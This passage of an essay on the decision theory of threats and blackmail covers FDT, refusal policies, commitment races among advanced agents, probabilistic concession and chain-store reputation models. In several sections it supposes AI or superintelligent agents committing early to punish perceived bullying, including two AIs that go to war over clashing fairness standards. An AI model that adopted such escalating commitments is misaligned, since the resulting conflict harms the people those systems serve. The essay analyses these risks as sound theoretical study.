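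*A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* turns this intuition into a principle that MacAskill calls Guaranteed Payoffs: an agent who is certain of her situation and of the payoff of each act should choose the act with the highest payoff. A victim who knows that refusing will ruin her violates this principle if she refuses.

Defenders of FDT reply that before the demand arrived, the victim did not know whether she would receive one, and her policy affected the odds. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, argue that agents who select policies will outperform agents who wait for the observation and then choose an act. An agent that selects policies can still adopt the policy "do whatever looks best once the demand has arrived" whenever it comes out best, while an agent that always decides afterwards is limited to that policy.

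A commenter under Schwarz's review similarly argued that if the predictor is fallible, refusers can face situations in which they do worse, but these are less likely than ones in which they do better. Schwarz had already granted that selfish FDT agents often do better on average across a population. But he thinks a somewhat better test is to compare each theory's results across a wide range of decision problems, regardless of how those problems came about. By that standard, payers do better whenever they face a demand. He admits he cannot prove that his test is the right one.

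The two sides could agree on every number and still disagree about which encounters to count. In the invented example, a critic who counts only the encounter where the demand has arrived finds paying better by 90. A defender also counts the encounters where the adversary left the refuser alone. Neither standard is clearly a mistake, and Schwarz makes the same point about his own dispute with FDT's defenders.

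*reframing lesswrong style decision theory as commitment*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests a way between them. It treats the reason to refuse as something outside decision theory, such as cooperating with one's past self, and claims that this gives the same recommendations in practice. But Parfit had already asked Gauthier, about a deterrer whose threat fails, "why should she remain faithful now?" The reframing makes refusal sound more familiar, but it doesn't answer that question for somebody who feels no obligation to her past self.

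Schwarz's *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem* considers agents who can bind their future selves completely. When the time comes, such an agent carries out her plan without deciding anything, so she may refuse even though, in Schwarz's view, she could not rationally decide to. The philosophical dispute makes little practical difference to a victim who can bind herself this way, since Parfit and Schwarz can both advise her to do so if the policy benefits her on average. It matters more to a victim who can't bind herself and expects to find refusal irrational when the demand comes, and an adversary that reads her decision procedure will see that she expects this.

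A disposition that helps in one problem can hurt in another. Schwarz illustrates this with Newcomb's Revenge, in which a demon puts a million dollars in an opaque box only for people who would take both boxes in the original Newcomb's problem, so one-boxers are at a disadvantage. Similarly, the Mechanical Blackmail can't show that refusing is a good policy in general, because its blackmailer never threatens a refuser. To judge the policy, a victim needs to know how often other adversaries threaten people who would refuse.

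### Mistaken threats and independent threats

A refuser may receive a threat from a scripted adversary, which never took her policy into account. Suppose it is certain to harm anyone who does not pay. When an FDT agent imagines her procedure refusing, the demand is still there, just as the lesion in the smoking lesion problem is there whether or not the agent smokes. Under FDT she should therefore pay, provided that no other adversary's behaviour depends on what she does.

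In the other situation, the adversary usually threatens only people who would pay, but it has mistaken this victim for one of them. She still loses 100 on this occasion by refusing. But an FDT agent reasons that if her procedure paid, she would also receive demands in all the encounters where the adversary would otherwise have left her alone. If these mistakes are rare enough, refusing remains the best policy.

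A policy of refusing threats fails against a predictor if it makes an exception for cases where the adversary has clearly misjudged the agent. Every threat a predictor makes to a committed refuser is a mistake, so the exception would cover every threat. The predictor would foresee that the agent would pay, and the threat would no longer be a mistake. This is why Yudkowsky and Soares have their agent Fiona refuse even when she knows that the blackmailer predicted wrongly.

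An exception can work if the adversary has no control over what triggers it. Suppose the islander's policy is to ignore threats until a rescue party arrives and to give in after that. The man with the bomb can't summon rescuers, so the exception loses her at most whatever he can extract on the last day, and it saves her life if he threatens her then. Someone who judges by policies can therefore agree with Parfit that she should hand over the coconut once the rescuers have landed. They disagree only if, as Parfit stipulates, no disposition with an exception would have protected her equally well.

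The lapse in the original story is harder to classify. During the lapse the man did not consider her disposition, so his threat did not depend on her policy. But he normally does consider it, which makes the threat look like an ordinary error of prediction. If his lapses always came with some sign that he couldn't fake, such as a high fever, she could treat threats made during a fever as a separate class and pay. Without a sign she can't distinguish them from calculated threats, so she has to answer both the same way. Whether she should refuse depends on how common the lapses are.

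### The undeterred-share rule

Let D be the demand, H the harm, and u the undeterred share, the rate at which threats still reach a refuser. Suppose that a payer receives a threat in every encounter, and that every adversary carries out its threat if she refuses. Over N encounters:

- someone who always pays loses N × D
- someone who always refuses loses N × u × H

Always refusing is better when u × H is less than D, which means that

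u < D/H.

In the invented example the limit is 10/100, or 10%. If payers receive threats in only half of their encounters, the limit falls to 5%, because a payer's average loss is halved. N cancels out, so the limit is the same whether a victim will meet one adversary or a thousand. Under Gauthier's revised test, the answer depends on the number of encounters. With an undeterred share of 2%, a victim who will have only one encounter in her life refuses if she follows the rule but pays if she follows Gauthier's test.

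Mistaken threats and independent threats both count towards u. If a fraction s of adversaries are scripted and the others mistakenly threaten a refuser with probability e, then u = s + (1 − s)e. The table shows the losses over 100 encounters.

| Adversaries | Threats to a refuser | Refuser's loss | Payer's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictors that never err | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Predictors that err 2% of the time | 2 | 200 | 1,000 |
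| 5% scripted, the rest err 2% of the time | 6.9 | 690 | 1,000 |
| 10% scripted, the rest never err | 10 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| All scripted | 100 | 10,000 | 1,000 |

In the third row, 5 of the 6.9 threats that reach a refuser come from scripted adversaries, so there is a 72% chance that no policy could have prevented a given demand. She should still refuse if she can't tell which kind it is, because her loss of 690 already includes the losses from refusing scripted threats. If she could reliably recognise those threats, she would do better to pay those 5 and refuse the other 1.9, for a total loss of 240. But other adversaries would then gain by pretending to be scripted.

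The rule also shows that FDT may not give the advice Schwarz objects to. Suppose the blackmailer demands $1 and ruin is as bad as losing $1,000,000. Refusing is then the better policy only if the undeterred share is below one in a million. If the blackmailer wrongly threatens one refuser in 100,000, which most people would call extremely reliable, refusers lose an average of $10 and payers lose $1, so FDT recommends paying. Making the payment smaller or the ruin worse makes refusal look more absurd, but it also lowers the error rate above which FDT recommends paying. Schwarz could respond by assuming a more reliable blackmailer. At one error in ten million, refusers lose only 10 cents on average and FDT recommends refusing, so the disagreement about standards returns.

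### When the harm is catastrophic

As the harm grows, the limit on the undeterred share shrinks in proportion. If the demand stays at 10, the limit is 1% for a harm of 1,000 and 0.01% for a harm of 100,000. If predictors err 2% of the time, refusing is worthwhile when the harm is 100, but when the harm is 1,000, a refuser loses 20 per encounter on average, twice as much as a payer.

A limit this low is also difficult to verify. To be 95% confident that her undeterred share is below 10%, a refuser needs about 29 independent encounters in a row without a threat. For 0.1%, she needs about 3,000. She may not notice most of these encounters, because an adversary that considers a threat and decides against it has no reason to tell her. When the harm is catastrophic, she will probably have to rely on knowing how the adversary makes its decisions, because her own experience can't provide enough evidence.

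Even the smallest undeterred share is too much for a victim who would accept no finite payment in exchange for a risk of the harm. But a victim threatened with death may still accept some risk of it, as on the island. There the alternative is slavery, and the relevant demand is everything a payer will have to give up over her lifetime. Let a free life be worth 1, death 0 and life as a slave x. If a threat-ignorer has a probability u of dying in one of the man's lapses, and otherwise lives free, her life is worth 1 − u on average, so ignoring threats is better if u is less than 1 − x. If slavery destroys half the value of her life, she should accept up to a 50% risk of death. Once the rescuers have landed, refusing would save her only the coconut, and almost any risk is too high.

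Some catastrophic threats would also ruin the adversary. Such a threat is worth making only if the victim is almost certain to concede, so she may not need to refuse every time to deter it. Suppose that the coconut is worth 1 to the man with the bomb, that his own life is worth 1,000,000, and that he loses nothing by making the threat itself. If the islander gives in 999 times out of 1,000, chosen at random, he gains just under 1 on average from a threat and loses 1,000. He therefore has no reason to threaten her. If he does so anyway in a lapse of judgment, her chance of dying is 0.1%, compared with 100% if she always refused.

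This only works against an adversary that can distinguish a 99.9% concession rate from a 100% one. The man on the island can if reading her disposition tells him the exact odds, but a stranger who knows of only ten earlier demands could not. It also helps less when the adversary loses little by carrying out its threat. In the invented example, the concession rate must stay below 5/13. A victim just under that rate loses about 65 on average from each threat she fails to deter, compared with 100 if she always refuses, and the undeterred share she can tolerate rises from 10% to about 15%.

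## Adversaries that only appear unresponsive

A natural repair to the policy of refusing threats is to refuse only adversaries that can predict you. A victim who follows this revised policy pays the mass mailer but refuses the blackmailer who has studied her. The blackmailer can then profit by looking like a mass mailer.

### Refusing only those who can predict you

In the invented example, the demand is 10, the harm is 100, and the adversary loses 2 by making a threat and another 3 by carrying it out. If the victim adopts this policy, an adversary that reads her decision procedure learns both the rule and its exception. If it threatens her openly, she refuses and it loses 5. If she takes it for a script, she pays and it gains 8. It will therefore pose as a script whenever it would lose less than 8 by posing. We call this pose a feigned script.

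Suppose 5% of adversaries are truly scripted and the rest read her procedure without error. If nobody can fool her, she loses an average of 0.5 per encounter by refusing selectively, compared with 5 by refusing everyone. If every adversary can pass as a script without giving anything up, she gives in to all of them and loses 10, the same as if she had never refused anything.

The simplest way for an adversary to look scripted is to pretend not to understand. It can also send somebody who has no authority to discuss terms, as companies do when they put customer service staff between an angry customer and anyone who could grant a refund. Or it can bind itself to a rule of never considering whether a victim will pay. An adversary bound by such a rule really is unresponsive when it makes the threat, but it chose to become so because victims pay unresponsive adversaries.

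This can happen without anyone planning it. Carrying poison is some burden to a poison dart frog, and the poison doesn't directly protect it, because a predator that eats the frog suffers too late to save it. Frogs have the poison because it changes what predators do. No single frog considers whether the predator in front of it will back off, but the poison probably wouldn't have evolved if predators never did. Someone who studied only the individual frog would call it scripted and miss the evolutionary process that made it so.

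Selective refusal requires some knowledge of one's adversaries, though not perfect knowledge, and an allowance for their incentive to deceive. How large that allowance must be depends mostly on how much they lose by deceiving.

### The stupid winner

Vladimir Slepnev described a game in which a weak player profits from being predictable, and Soares and Fallenstein retell it in their paper on idealized decision theory. A human and a much more powerful agent each write a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives the number of dollars they wrote; otherwise, both get nothing. The powerful agent follows updateless decision theory (UDT) and can simulate the human completely.

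Two such agents playing each other could presumably settle on $5 each. But the human knows that his opponent will simulate him, so he writes 9. The agent simulates him, finds the 9, and writes 1, because that earns it $1 and anything higher earns it nothing. Slepnev called this the stupid winner paradox. The human's 9 works like a threat because it leaves the agent to choose between $1 and an outcome in which both get nothing, which the human would also much rather avoid.

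When Slepnev included the paradox in a list of open problems, one reader argued that there was nothing to solve, because the game's description stipulates that the weak player is a rock with "$9" painted on it. Nobody can bargain with a rock, so on this view the agent is right to take the remaining dollar, and the same agent would have done well against a rock with a smaller number on it.

Thirteen years later, someone replied that the weak player is not a rock, because he chooses 9 by reasoning about his opponent. He knows that the opponent will simulate him whatever he decides, treat the result as settled and play the best response to it, so he demands 9. If he had expected the opponent to write 5 regardless of the simulation, the same reasoning would have led him to write 5.

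The later reply is better, at least for a human who reasons in this way. Asking whether the threat would have come anyway gives the same answer, since a second agent that always writes 5 would have faced a different demand. However, the 9 is already fixed by the time the agent runs its simulation. A different human might write 9 because he always writes 9, and the agent would see the same number, so it has to look at why each human chose 9 to tell them apart.

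UDT was supposed to protect agents from this kind of pressure, but a UDT agent still takes into account the results of its calculations, and it learns the human's number by calculating it. The obvious remedy is to make the agent "logically updateless", so that it chooses its policy as if it had not yet done the calculation. Nobody knows how to do this without causing other problems. An agent needs some of its calculations to choose sensibly, and if it commits after too little thought, it may commit to something foolish.

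A more modest suggestion is for the agent not to run the simulation. Slepnev answered that the existing formal versions of UDT did not include the option to stop thinking. Unlike a person, who can leave an envelope sealed, an agent built to use all its computing power before acting would run the simulation.

### Commitment races

If an agent loses by learning what its opponent will do, it has a reason to commit before it learns, and so does its opponent. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, describes how the first to commit can take almost everything when both agents choose only by the expected consequences of their acts and give no weight to how the situation came about. He calls such agents bullies, because they threaten anyone who seems likely to give in without retaliating, and cowards, because they give in to any credible threat unless their reputation is at stake.

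Which agent moves "first" here depends on how much each has learned about the other when it commits, not on which commits earlier in time. In Slepnev's game, the powerful agent moves second even if it writes down its number a day before the human does, because it has already simulated him. Thinking harder about an opponent can therefore be a disadvantage, so agents are under pressure to commit while they still understand little.

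Two agents may both commit early, without knowing about each other, and later find that their commitments conflict. In Kokotajlo's example, two AIs each resolve to punish bullying, but one counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, while the other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution as its threshold. When they meet years later, they go to war.

The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions are both respectable definitions of a fair split. Nash's maximises the product of the two parties' gains, while Kalai and Smorodinsky's gives each party the same fraction of the most it could get. Suppose Ann and Bob are dividing 10 units, and Bob has no use for more than 5. Nash's solution gives them 5 each. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives Ann 6.67 and Bob 3.33, which is two-thirds of each one's maximum. If Ann insists on 6.67 and Bob on 5, their demands add up to 11.67, more than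 there is to divide. Each then has reason to call the other a bully, even though neither is trying to exploit the other.

Yudkowsky believes that capable agents would avoid such races, which he thinks occur only if agents respond foolishly to an opponent that seems committed. If someone demands $6 out of $10 and Yudkowsky considers $5 fair, he gives in with a probability slightly below 5/6. The person demanding $6 then gets just under $5 on average, so they would have done better to ask for a fair share, and committing to the $6 earlier would not have helped. Yudkowsky expects any correct theory of bargaining to have this property, though he admits that he cannot derive it from first principles. Wei Dai, who proposed UDT, is less sure that a good solution exists even in theory. He has thought about the problem on and off since 2009 and does not know how to generalise Yudkowsky's answer beyond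 this particular game.

DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, argues that committing to a fair demand works only if nearly every capable agent adopts the same policy, or if the other party observes your policy and chooses its best response. He finds neither condition plausible. Agents that share a decision theory may still model a situation differently or start from different beliefs about whom they will meet, so an agent that commits to fair demands can't be sure that others will. The other party may also refuse to choose its policy as a best response to yours, for the same reason you refuse to do so with theirs, which is that it would allow exploitation.

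DiGiovanni argues that being updateless doesn't help with this. It can save an agent from a commitment it made only because it overlooked an alternative. But if two updateless agents both ignore what they know about each other's demands, each is again choosing blindly, and each demands more the more it expects the other to yield.

He also doubts Yudkowsky's proposal for limiting the damage when parties have different ideas of fairness. Under it, each party answers an offer it considers unfair with a series of offers that are worse for both, until the two series meet at a bargain that wastes something but avoids a fight. A party that expects its opponent to back down may refuse to take part, because ruling out the worst outcome would give the opponent less to fear and it might demand more.

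A commitment has no effect on someone who does not see it. In a game of chicken, a driver wearing a blindfold can defeat an opponent who throws his steering wheel out of the window. Kokotajlo replied that putting on the blindfold is itself a commitment to act on one's prior beliefs whatever the other driver does. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025), a post about artificial superintelligence (ASI), builds on the same idea. It argues that an agent can think for as long as it likes, provided it commits before looking at the other side's commitment. Two sensible agents would then choose nearly compatible demands. If each demanded 51% of a pie and punished the other in proportion to the overlap, each would end up with 47%, only three points less than an even split.

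Within days he was less confident. An agent may find it hard to think carefully about its own commitment without imagining the other party accurately enough to be influenced by that party. He now claims only that proportionate punishment would keep a small overlap from turning into a disaster.

Kokotajlo and DiGiovanni both expect capable agents to avoid the worst conflicts most of the time. DiGiovanni's reason is that extreme demands are riskier because fewer agents will accept them than fair ones. In the invented example, an adversary that binds itself to threaten before learning anything gains 8 from each victim who makes an exception for unresponsive adversaries and loses 5 on each victim who doesn't. The adversary gains on average by binding itself if more than 5/13 of victims, about 38%, make the exception. If adversaries expect fewer than that, they have no reason to race to commit.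 Yudkowsky's optimism is justified if most victims are known to make no exception, but the intelligence of either party alone does not justify it. Agents could also reduce the risk by making commitments that take effect only later or that they can revoke.

### Conceding slightly too rarely

Mikhail Samin extended Yudkowsky's answer into a general rule for threats. You respond to what the other party does and ignore how it came to do it. If it makes an unfair demand, you concede with the highest probability that still leaves it slightly worse off, on average, than if it had behaved fairly. An adversary gains nothing by pretending to follow a script, because you would treat one that really follows a script the same way.

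The rule comes from the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split $10 and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. A player who rejects every offer below $5 gives proposers a reason to be fair but gets nothing from those who aren't. In Yudkowsky's example of the probabilistic rule, she accepts an offer of $4 just under 5/6 of the time. One reader suggested accepting with a probability equal to the share offered, which is 40% for an offer of $4. That also deters unfair offers, but it loses more money than necessary.

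Samin's main example is a game of Chicken. Two drivers head towards each other, and if neither swerves, each loses 100. If only one swerves, he loses 1 and the other gains 5. If both swerve, neither gains or loses. Samin assumes that the fair arrangement is to toss a coin for who swerves, which is worth 2 to each driver on average.

Now suppose the other driver commits to going straight. If you swerve with probability p, he can expect

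5p − 100(1 − p) = 105p − 100.

This is less than 2 if p is below 102/105, or about 97.1%, so you swerve 97% of the time. The other driver then averages 1.85 and would have done better to accept the coin toss. You lose an average of 3.97. You would have lost 100 by never swerving and only 1 by always swerving, but always swerving would have rewarded his commitment.

The same calculation covers each of these games. Let G be what the adversary gains if you concede, L what it loses if you refuse, and F what it could have had by behaving fairly. The adversary does worse on average by committing than by behaving fairly if you concede with a probability below (F + L)/(G + L). For a plain threat, F is zero because an adversary that makes no threat gets nothing, and the formula gives the familiar threshold q*.

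| Situation | G | L | F | Highest safe concession rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ultimatum game, offer of $4 | 6 | 0 | 5 | 5/6, or 83% |
| Ultimatum game, offer of $1 | 9 | 0 | 5 | 5/9, or 56% |
| Chicken | 5 | 100 | 2 | 102/105, or 97% |
| Invented example | 8 | 5 | 0 | 5/13, or 38% |

In Chicken, the rule looks almost painless because a crash hurts the driver who commits as much as it hurts you. Even a 3% risk of losing 100 is enough to deter him. In the invented example, the adversary loses only 5 when its victim refuses, so she must refuse more than 60% of the time to deter it, and she loses 100 each time she does. The rule therefore harms the victim more when the adversary has less to lose.

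To use the formula, a victim has to know the adversary's payoffs. If she knows nothing about them, Samin advises her not to concede at all. If she knows something, she can concede with a probability low enough that she is certain the adversary doesn't gain by threatening her. In the invented example, if she knows the demand but otherwise only that the adversary loses at least 1 in total by making the threat and carrying it out, the highest probability of conceding that she can be sure is safe is 1/11, about 9%. This lowers her average loss from a threat only from 100 to about 92. Partial knowledge doesn't help her much unless it rules out threats that the adversary loses little by making and carrying out.

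Conceding at random also has practical drawbacks. A negotiator who decided a hostage's fate by chance would have trouble defending this in public, and most kidnappers would not understand what he was doing. He could publish how often he had conceded in similar cases, but there may be too few cases to estimate the rate.

### Stones that somebody threw

Samin applies his rule even to a stone with "Threat" written on it. He argues that a victim who looks only at the act will have fewer stones thrown at her, because nobody gains by hiding behind a stone. A reader objected that this cannot be right for real stones. If a boulder rolls towards your car, you know nothing about its payoffs, so following the advice for unknown payoffs seems to mean staying in its path.

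Samin replied that by a stone he meant a player with fixed behaviour in a game with known payoffs. A driver should swerve to avoid a natural boulder, because refusing to swerve would not reduce the number of boulders. But she should not swerve for a boulder that someone put in her way because drivers swerve, or for an agent that made itself behave like a boulder for the same reason, whether or not it had her in mind.

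This answer is sensible, but it weakens the rule. The driver can ignore what is going on inside the boulder, but she has to know where it came from. A similar difficulty arises with a mortgage lender, which will repossess the house of someone who doesn't pay because it would rather have a borrower who does. Its letter saying so is therefore a warning, and a homeowner who treated it as a threat and refused to pay would lose her house. An agent that responds only to acts still needs to find out whether somebody arranged the act to influence people like her.

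A commenter on the 2025 post gave a reason for refusing a converted agent even if it can no longer change its mind: refusal discourages the earlier decision to convert. If agents that turn themselves into rocks do badly, fewer of them will do it. Hiding the conversion doesn't work for long either, because once most of the rocks making demands turn out to be former bargainers, victims will become suspicious of all rocks.

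The post's author then found a problem that he thought could be fatal to his argument. Suppose you refuse converted agents in general but yield to one that converted before it could foresee that you would make this exception. The exception cannot have encouraged that agent to convert, so yielding seems to spare you the harm with no downside. But if victims make this exception, agents that convert without thinking do well, and the race to commit early begins again.

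The exception is right about an adversary that really did not foresee your refusal, since it would have made the threat whatever your policy was. But to apply the exception you would have to know what the adversary foresaw, and one that planned everything will say it planned nothing, which is another way of posing as a script. The author hoped that even simple minds might share enough reasoning with a complex one to anticipate its refusal. That would help with adversaries that reason a little, but not with a program that doesn't reason at all.

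### What a disguise costs

The arithmetic below applies ideas from Samin and the other writers to the invented example, but none of it is theirs. Suppose a share s of adversaries is scripted to threaten everyone and to carry out the threat whenever they are refused. The rest read the victim's procedure without error and threaten her only if they expect to profit. A victim who treats all of them alike has three main options.

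As before, always paying costs her 10 per encounter and always refusing costs her 100s. If she concedes just under 5/13 of the time, only the scripts threaten her, and she pays some of them. Each scripted threat then costs her

(5/13 × 10) + (8/13 × 100) = 850/13, or about 65,

so she loses about 65s per encounter. With 5% scripts, the three policies cost her 10, 5 and about 3.3.

Conceding at random reduces the losses from flat refusal by about a third and gives adversaries no reason to disguise themselves. It is still an expensive way to deal with real scripts, since paying each of them would cost only 10. She can do better if passing as a script costs an adversary something. Call this cost m. An adversary that poses as a script, and meets a concession rate of q, expects to gain

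10q − 2 − 3(1 − q) − m = 13q − 5 − m.

This is not positive as long as q is at most (5 + m)/13. The victim can therefore concede to evidently responsive adversaries just under 5/13 of the time and to apparent scripts up to (5 + m)/13 of the time, without any adversary gaining by moving from one group to the other.

If m is 4, she can concede to apparent scripts 9/13 of the time, or about 69%. She then loses an average of about 38 per scripted threat, or 38s per encounter. If m is 8, the rate reaches 100%, because an adversary that disguised itself as a script would lose as much from the disguise as it could gain.

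| Cost of disguise, m | Safe concession rate to apparent scripts | Average loss from a scripted threat | Share of scripts up to which this beats paying everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 38% | 65 | 15% |
| 2 | 54% | 52 | 19% |
| 4 | 69% | 38 | 27% |
| 6 | 85% | 24 | 42% |
| 8 | 100% | 10 | 100% |

Each extra unit of m saves the victim almost 7 on every scripted threat. If a fifth of her adversaries are scripts, it is worth her spending up to about 1.4 per encounter to make disguises one unit more expensive. She might do this by insisting on some proof of being a script that a responsive adversary would find hard to produce. (The figures assume that adversaries know her exact rates. An adversary that misjudges them may threaten her by mistake and add to the undeterred share.)

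One such proof is that the adversary threatens people who will never pay. Real scripts do this constantly, but a responsive adversary avoids it because it loses 5 on every threat to a committed refuser. If it has to threaten two known refusers for each victim who pays, it loses 10 to keep up the disguise and gains only 8. A victim surrounded by committed refusers can therefore be more lenient towards apparent scripts than one whose neighbours all pay.

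She can also try to detect impostors, even if she often fails. Suppose a disguise costs nothing, but she detects half of the impostors and always refuses them. An impostor then loses 5 half of the time. She can safely concede to the adversaries that still look like scripts 10/13 of the time, or about 77%, because an undetected impostor then gains an average of 5, which offsets the loss when it is detected. Her average loss from a real script falls from 65 to about 31. If she also mistakes a tenth of real scripts for impostors and refuses them, this loss rises to about 38, the same as with a disguise that costs 4.

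Detection helps only because the impostors she catches do worse than they would have done without the disguise. If she treated them like any other responsive adversary and conceded just under 5/13 of the time, they would lose practically nothing by being caught, and a free disguise would still be worth trying. She therefore has to commit to refusing detected impostors outright before they approach her.

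For a demand D, a cost c of making the threat, a cost k of carrying it out and a cost m of imitating a script, the safe concession rate to apparent scripts is (c + k + m)/(D + k), up to a maximum of 100%. Paying all of them is safe if m is at least D − c, regardless of k. Extortion by email is close to the worst case for a victim, because sending one more message costs almost nothing and a person can easily imitate a program. If D is 10, c is 0.1, and both k and m are zero, the safe rate is 1%, so the victim has to refuse nearly every such message, however automated it looks.

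## Building a record of refusals against an adversary that learns

An adversary that judges a victim by her record cannot learn that she has resolved to refuse until she has refused somebody. She therefore takes some loss at the start, even if the policy works well later. Economists have studied this problem since the 1970s, mostly through the example of an established firm that tries to scare off competitors with price wars. A competitor entering the firm's market is like an adversary making a threat, and a price war is like a refusal. The price war hurts both sides, and the firm gains from it only if later competitors take notice.

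### The chain store paradox

*The Chain Store Paradox* (Selten, 1974; published in a journal in 1978) describes a chain store with branches in 20 towns, each with one potential competitor. The competitors decide one after another whether to open a shop, and each knows everything that happened before. In the version in *The Chain-Store Paradox Revisited* (Trockel, 1986), the store earns 5 in a town where nobody enters, 2 if it shares the market peacefully, and nothing if it starts a price war. A competitor earns 1 by staying out, 2 by sharing, and nothing in a price war.

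If everyone is rational and everyone knows it, the store never fights and all 20 competitors enter. In the last town the store has no later competitors to deter, so it will share, and the last competitor will enter whatever has happened before. A price war in the second-last town therefore can't affect the last one, so the store will share there too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier town, back to the first. Yet it seems obvious that the store should fight the first few competitors. If it fights seven and the next nine stay away, it has already earned 45, while sharing all 20 markets would earn it only 40.

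A victim who compares acts is in the same position if everybody knows how many demands she can face. In the invented example, she will pay the last demand because she loses 10 by paying and 100 by refusing. Refusing the second-to-last demand would teach the last adversary nothing useful, so she pays that one too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier demand, so with 100 encounters she pays 100 times and loses 1,000.

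Selten was disturbed by this disagreement between logic and plausible behaviour, and thought that explaining what people do would require a theory of limited rationality. Rosenthal suggested treating such games as one-person decision problems, in which each player assigns probabilities to the others' later choices and works backwards from those. A competitor who has watched seven price wars could then reasonably expect an eighth. Under the original reasoning he could not, because he began certain that the store would share, and no number of price wars can change a belief held with certainty.

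### A small doubt is enough

*Reputation and Imperfect Information* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982) removes that certainty by having competitors think there is a small chance that the store is "strong", meaning that it prefers fighting to sharing. Otherwise it is "weak" and has the usual payoffs. A strong store never shares, so a store that shares even once proves that it is weak. From then on Selten's reasoning applies, and every remaining competitor enters. A weak store therefore has a lot to lose by sharing early, and will fight to hide that it is weak.

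In their units, a competitor gains b if the store shares and loses 1 − b if it fights, so entry is worthwhile only when the chance of a fight is below b. (In the invented example, b is 8/13.) If n competitors are left and the store gains more from keeping one out than it loses in one fight, the next competitor stays out whenever the probability that the store is strong exceeds b<sup>n</sup>. If b is 1/2, this threshold halves with every additional competitor. A one-in-a-thousand chance that the store is strong is then enough to keep competitors out as long as more than ten remain.

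Deterrence breaks down only near the end. Suppose b is 1/2 and the suspicion is 10%. Nobody enters until three competitors are left, when the threshold rises to 1/8. If the next competitor enters, a weak store fights a third of the time and a strong store always fights. The competitor therefore faces a 40% chance of a fight, which is low enough to make entering worthwhile. A quarter of those fights come from strong stores, so a fight raises the suspicion to 25%, which leaves the following competitor indifferent between entering and staying out.

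Before those last few towns, the store in this model deters competitors without ever having fought anyone. The competitors work out that even a weak store would fight to protect its reputation, so none of them enters. They see only the store's past acts, but much of the deterrence comes from their understanding of its incentives, so they are not purely record-based adversaries.

Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, reached the same result by assuming a different doubt. Their firm is certain to lose by fighting in any single market, but its competitors see a small chance that it will always fight, or always share the market, whatever the circumstances. Kreps and Wilson credit Milgrom with observing that the result can hold even if every competitor knows the store is weak, as long as they aren't sure the others know it.

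Milgrom and Roberts also include competitors whose alternatives are so poor that they enter even when a price war is certain. For a victim of threats, these correspond to scripted adversaries. The two economists derive how much a firm should be willing to lose in a fight when some of its competitors are like this. The answer depends on the firm's discount factor δ, the weight it gives to the next round relative to the current one. If δ is 0.95, a loss of 100 in the next round counts as 95 now.

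Their condition is easy to translate into the invented example. Let u be the undeterred share, and suppose that one refusal convinces every adversary that responds to incentives, while one payment invites a demand in every later round. By refusing, the victim loses 100 now and an average of 100u in each later round. By paying, she loses 10 in every round. Refusing is better if

100 + 100uδ/(1 − δ) < 10/(1 − δ),

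which simplifies to δ(1 − u) > 0.9. For a perfectly patient victim, with δ equal to 1, the limit on u is the familiar 10%. With δ at 0.95, it falls to about 5%. If δ is 0.9 or less, a record of refusal isn't worth building even if it would deter everyone, and Kreps and Wilson's own condition on the discount factor gives the same figure.

Jung, Kagel and Levin (1994), in *On the Existence of Predatory Pricing*, tested the chain store game in the laboratory. Each monopolist faced a series of different entrants over eight periods. In any single period, weak monopolists did best by giving way and strong ones by fighting. But many weak monopolists fought all the entrants they met in the early periods. Monopolists often fought even when the experimenters had not created any strong ones, as one would expect if people bring their own doubts about each other to the laboratory. However, behaviour contradicted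 several of Kreps and Wilson's more detailed predictions and also departed from more general models of the same kind.

The experiment gives stronger support to the idea that people fight early to discourage others than to the theory of exactly when they will stop. Bruttel and Glöckner (2017) think the extreme simplicity of its choices limits how far its results apply to real markets. They also describe a classroom experiment by Capra and colleagues, with several markets, in which incumbent firms only sometimes achieved a monopoly.

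### What a patient victim can guarantee

Kreps and Wilson's result depends on which unusual type of store the competitors think they might face. Wolitzky points out in his MIT lecture slides, *Reputation Effects in Repeated Games* (2024), that a small chance of a store that always shares would change nothing. Other types can support many different outcomes. A victim usually doesn't know what her adversaries suspect, so she would like a guarantee that holds for a wide range of suspicions.

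*Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player* (Fudenberg and Levine, 1989) proves a lower bound on the payoff of a long-lived player who can build a reputation. She meets an endless series of opponents, each of whom plays once, cares only about that round and has seen every earlier act. The opponents may consider all sorts of types possible, as long as they give some positive probability to the type that always takes the act to which she would most like to commit. In any Nash equilibrium (a set of strategies in which nobody gains by changing only their own), her payoff is then at least close to what a visible commitment would have brought, and any shortfall shrinks toward zero as she becomes more patient.

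The proof counts surprises. In the invented example, an adversary threatens only if it thinks the chance of a refusal is at most 8/13. If the victim refuses anyway, Bayes' rule divides the probability that she is a committed refuser by the chance the adversary gave to a refusal, so this probability grows by a factor of at least 13/8. A probability can't exceed 1, so this can happen only a limited number of times. If the initial probability is μ, the number of threats is at most

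ln μ / ln(8/13).

For μ = 0.001 the bound is 14.2, so a victim who always refuses will receive at most 14 threats, whatever else the adversaries believe about her.

*Reputation* (Manea, 2016) shows that if there are at most K bad rounds, the player's average payoff is at least δ<sup>K</sup> times the commitment payoff plus 1 − δ<sup>K</sup> times the worst payoff. The bound cautiously assumes that all the bad rounds come first, when they count most. For the victim, the commitment payoff is zero and the worst is −100, so always refusing is certain to beat paying 10 every round if δ<sup>K</sup> is above 0.9.

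| Initial probability that she is a committed refuser | Most threats she can receive | Discount factor above which refusing surely pays |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 4 | 0.974 |
| 1 in 100 | 9 | 0.988 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 14 | 0.993 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 28 | 0.996 |

Suspicion matters little, since an adversary that is 100,000 times less inclined to believe in committed refusers needs to see only seven times as many refusals. The victim also doesn't have to convince adversaries that she is committed. They only have to expect her to refuse the next threat, whether they attribute this to stubbornness or to concern for her reputation.

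The guarantee holds only if some adversaries think the target might be a committed refuser. If they are as certain as Selten's competitors that it is not, μ is zero and the number of threats has no limit.

### Responses that nobody sees

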